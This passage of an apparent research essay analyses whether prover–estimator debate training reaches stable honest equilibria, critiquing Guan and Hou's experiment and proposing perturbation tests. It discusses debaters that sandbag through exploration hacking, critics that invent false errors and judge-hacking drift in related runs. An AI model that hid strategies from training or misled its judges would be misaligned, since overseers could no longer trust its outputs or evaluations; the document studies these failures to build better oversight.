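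We can't establish the third part of claim 1. A dishonest local equilibrium can attract play too, and derivatives at the current policies provide little information about strategies that the debaters rarely use. If a debater uses a winning argument once in a million debates, there is only about a 10% chance that the argument appears in 100,000 training debates. The debater would look settled whether it avoided the argument deliberately or had never found it.

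Buhl and colleagues suggest checking for exploration hacking by holding the prover fixed and training the estimator further. If the prover's reward does not fall much, that is some evidence that it was not holding back. In a zero-sum game, the estimator gains whatever the prover loses, so the same run also tests whether the estimator was close to its best reply. The run can still miss a strategy that the estimator fails to explore.

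### The experiment by Guan and Hou

UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* lists implementing a probabilistic debate protocol with existing language models as an open problem. Guan and Hou describe their work as the first end-to-end attempt to do this for prover–estimator debate. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. Larger commercial models acted as the oracle, which judged the final subclaim by majority vote over several checks.

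The prover and the estimator started as two copies of the same Llama model, with 1 billion parameters in the main experiment and 3 or 8 billion in two others. The estimator learned in every iteration by minimising its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the oracle's verdict of 0 or 1. The prover learned only every fifth iteration, using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same question and reinforces the better ones. Its training also penalised KL divergence, a measure of how far its outputs had moved from the starting model's.

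The main experiment ran for up to 100 iterations. The estimator's accuracy stayed near 0.6 without a clear trend, and its Brier score kept fluctuating. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, with occasional brief positive spikes. Its KL divergence stayed almost flat, and Guan and Hou write that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same. The larger models did no better, with the Brier score still fluctuating heavily and the prover's reward staying near zero. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level.

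Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives of prover–estimator debate do not produce equilibria that gradient-based training can learn. They don't think this refutes the protocol, but they call the failures structural rather than a matter of scale.

### What a prover that barely moved can show

The results are good evidence that this training set-up did not work, but much weaker evidence about equilibria. Training can only leave an honest equilibrium if it is first near one, and Guan and Hou started from ordinary language models that could not reliably produce coherent arguments. The prover's policy also hardly moved, so there is little sign that training was approaching a different attractor. Guan and Hou write in the abstract that the agents converged to degenerate strategies, which is hard to reconcile with the flat KL divergence. The results also include no final-answer accuracy, so they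 do not show how often the prover defended correct answers.

The prover had little opportunity to learn because it was updated only once every five iterations. It received at most 20 updates in 100 iterations, and 24 in the 120 iterations of the 8-billion-parameter run. A run with so few updates could be mistaken for a converged one if convergence is judged by diminishing returns.

The KL penalty may also have kept the prover close to its starting model. Suppose the prover is honest with probability p, honesty earns g more than lying, and the penalty has weight β. Maximising gp minus β times the divergence raises the log-odds of honesty by only g/β from their starting value. With g = 0.01 and β = 0.05, a prover that starts out honest half the time would end up honest 55% of the time. Guan and Hou do not report β, so it is unclear how much this mattered.

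Game dynamics probably don't explain the estimator's results. The prover barely changed, so the estimator saw nearly the same kinds of subclaims throughout, and its task was close to ordinary supervised learning. The Brier score is also strictly convex in each probability, unlike the estimator's loss in the original protocol. If the estimator could not improve under these conditions, the more likely causes are noisy labels, incoherent subclaims, too little training or a model too weak for the task.

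The game also differed from the one in the theorem. The estimator was trained to minimise its Brier score rather than the prover's payoff, so the game was no longer zero-sum. As Guan and Hou describe it, the prover did not choose which answer to defend, and the stakes did not grow from round to round. The theorem also requires stable arguments made of subclaims that the prover can answer, but Guan and Hou diagnosed that the subclaims had drifted away from the original claims. An honest equilibrium may therefore not have existed for these models in this game.

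Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers can judge whether training has succeeded by comparing the prover's average payoff with the minimum that the theorem guarantees an honest prover. By that standard, a negative reward indicates failure, although the comparison is loose because Guan and Hou use different rewards. A high payoff would be harder to interpret, because the payoff is informative only if the estimator is close to its best reply. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, a dishonest prover that earns 0.01 per debate from a careless estimator's mistakes gets about 41 times the guaranteed minimum.

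Guan and Hou acknowledge most of the practical limits. Their models were small, their debate trees were shallow, the oracle's rewards were noisy, and nothing in training directly rewarded good decompositions. They did not measure obfuscation. The 8-billion-parameter run took four days and 200 GB of memory. These limits are reasons to doubt that the failure is structural, especially since UK AISI notes that oversight methods often show measurable effects only in very large models.

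A larger run with a simpler protocol shows that gradient training can change debaters substantially. Wells, Velja and colleagues (*RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, 2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to propose and criticise solutions to competition mathematics problems. The run used 100 updates of 512 debates each, about 51,000 in total, and cost about $250. The proposer's accuracy rose under every protocol they tried, although they report only one random seed. Their critic gave no probabilities, so the result does not show that prover–estimator debate would work at the same scale.

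Guan and Hou propose working on the parts separately before training them together. They would first make the oracle's verdicts reliable, then collect coherent decompositions and train the estimator on them until it is well calibrated. Next, they would train the prover against a frozen estimator and restrict subclaims to a few fixed types. They would then train both jointly, with many estimator updates per prover update and a slower-learning prover. Tests on obfuscated arguments would come last. Following this order would also produce much of what is needed to test local stability.

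### A test of return after a small perturbation

Researchers could test local stability directly by starting from honest policies, slightly changing one debater's policy and continuing to train. They would need questions with known answers and a version of the protocol with a large incentive to be honest. A single round with ρ = 2 guarantees an honest prover a payoff of 0.25, about 1,000 times as much as five rounds with ρ = 4.

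To reach the starting point, the researchers first train the prover on correct answers with sound decompositions, and the estimator on accurate probabilities. They then train the two jointly until their behaviour stops changing. Finally, they briefly train each debater against a frozen copy of the other to check that the starting point is an equilibrium.

**Perturbation.** Suppose the prover answers 2% of questions wrongly. The researchers fine-tune a copy until it answers 4% wrongly, then continue joint training from both versions on the same questions. In other runs, they bias the estimator's first probability by a few percentage points instead. With about 2,300 test questions, the initial difference of 2 percentage points is four times its standard error. Doubling the perturbation should roughly double the response. If it doesn't, the perturbation is too large for a local test.

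Adding random noise to the weights would be a poor substitute. In a network with a billion parameters, a random disturbance typically has about 0.003% of its length along any given direction. If play is unstable along a single direction, the disturbance's component in that direction must grow about 30,000-fold before it is as large as the original disturbance. Researchers who stopped earlier could mistake an unstable equilibrium for a stable one.

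**Measurement.** The main quantity to measure is the gap in the rate of wrong answers between the perturbed and unperturbed runs. This gap need not shrink exponentially, because plain policy gradient slows down near full honesty. The rate of wrong answers takes about 106 units of time to fall from 4% back to 2% at a margin of 0.25, according to the formula for a single logit, and about 108,000 at the margin guaranteed by five rounds with ρ = 4. A short run at this smaller margin would show no visible movement even if honesty were stable.

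The researchers should not require every behaviour to return, because honest equilibria can differ in how alert the prover is. They can measure alertness separately by planting errors in the estimator's probabilities during evaluation and counting how often the prover correctly says whether a probability is too high or too low. A steady fall in that rate would be an early warning, even if all answers were still correct.

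A KL penalty towards the honest policy would pull the perturbed prover back whatever the debate rewards are. The researchers should leave the penalty out, or use the perturbed policy as its reference, which makes it harder for the prover to return to the honest policy. They should also train one perturbed prover with a reward for correct answers. If that prover doesn't return either, the problem lies in the learning set-up, and the debate runs aren't evidence about stability. Guan and Hou didn't report a control of this kind for their experiment.

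**Update ratio.** The researchers repeat the test with 1, 5 and 20 estimator updates per prover update, and compare the runs after equal numbers of prover updates. The results, together with those of the frozen-opponent runs from the starting point, would distinguish between several explanations.

| Gap after the perturbation | Training against a frozen opponent | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
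| Shrinks at every ratio | Neither debater gains | Attracting honest equilibrium |
| Shrinks at every ratio | A debater gains | Honest play at a non-Nash attractor |
| Shrinks only with many estimator updates | Only the prover gains | Leader–follower equilibrium that needs a fast estimator |
| Grows at every ratio | Neither debater gains | Honest equilibrium that repels play |
| Grows at every ratio | A debater gains | Honest play was not an equilibrium |
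| Stays the same | Neither debater gains | Neutral direction, or too weak a learning signal |

Researchers could estimate eigenvalues from a small version of the game Jacobian J, restricted to a few chosen directions, rather than from the full matrix. These directions might include the prover's rate of wrong answers, its alertness and the estimator's bias. For each direction, they would shift the policies by ε each way, measure how both players' gradients change between the two points, and divide by 2ε. Five directions require ten gradient estimates and give a 5 × 5 matrix.

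If one debate's gradient estimate has a standard deviation of 1 in each direction and ε is 0.1, reaching a standard error of 0.05 per matrix entry takes 20,000 debates per gradient estimate. The total is 200,000 debates, which would cost about $1,000 at Wells and colleagues' prices. The small matrix can miss an instability that lies outside the chosen directions, so researchers should check that its prediction matches the speed of return in the perturbation runs.

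UK AISI proposes a related test in which a red team trains misaligned behaviour into a model, and other researchers then measure how much of it remains after alignment training. Because this disturbance is large, it tests how far from the honest equilibrium play can start and still reach it. Training could fail to restore honesty even if that equilibrium is locally stable.

### Debate runs that did part of the test

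*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports the closest published result. One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both roles in a debate, a generator that solves mathematics problems and a critic, before a weaker, frozen judge. In some runs, the researchers instructed the generator to give wrong answers. Accuracy in these runs started much lower than in runs with the usual instructions, but training raised it to a similar peak. Late in training, the generator did not follow the instruction to mislead.

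This shows that debate rewards can remove a large disturbance, but not that an honest equilibrium attracts play. The runs began before play had reached any equilibrium, and accuracy also recovered when the generator trained without a critic, so the judge's reward alone was enough for recovery. With a weakened judge and no critic, accuracy rose and then fell as the generator learned to exploit the judge, so a test that stopped at the peak would have counted that run as a success. Brown, Kirch and colleagues (2026) likewise fine-tuned debaters to answer wrongly and found that self-play debate training moved them back towards the original model's accuracy, more slowly in some conditions than in others.

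When the researchers told the critic to mislead a weakened judge, it invented errors in the generator's work, and training did not return it to honest behaviour. Even when they told it to confirm correct solutions, it often did so early in training but rarely later. In that game the critic earns more reward the more the judge is inclined to reject the solution, so confirming a correct solution is not its best reply if a false objection can sway the judge. Wells and colleagues saw the same drift. Their critic learned to attack every solution harshly, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones while the proposer's accuracy kept rising. The estimator in prover–estimator debate has different incentives, since misstating probabilities lowers its reward against an alert, honest prover with stable arguments.

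In the Gemini experiment, the researchers also checked whether the debaters were still changing, though without applying a perturbation. They paired saved versions of each debater with opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. The generator's win rate against a fixed critic rose until about 40% of the way through training, and the critic stopped improving at about 25%. After that, they saw no consistent trend and no clear cycling. This is better evidence of settling than a flat win rate in self-play, but the opponents were only 5% of the run apart, so the check could have missed a slow cycle.

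They had also cut the learning rate to a quarter of the single-player value to keep two-player training stable. This fits the theory, in which rotation between players lowers the largest stable step size, but without eigenvalue estimates it is unclear whether rotation was why they needed smaller steps.
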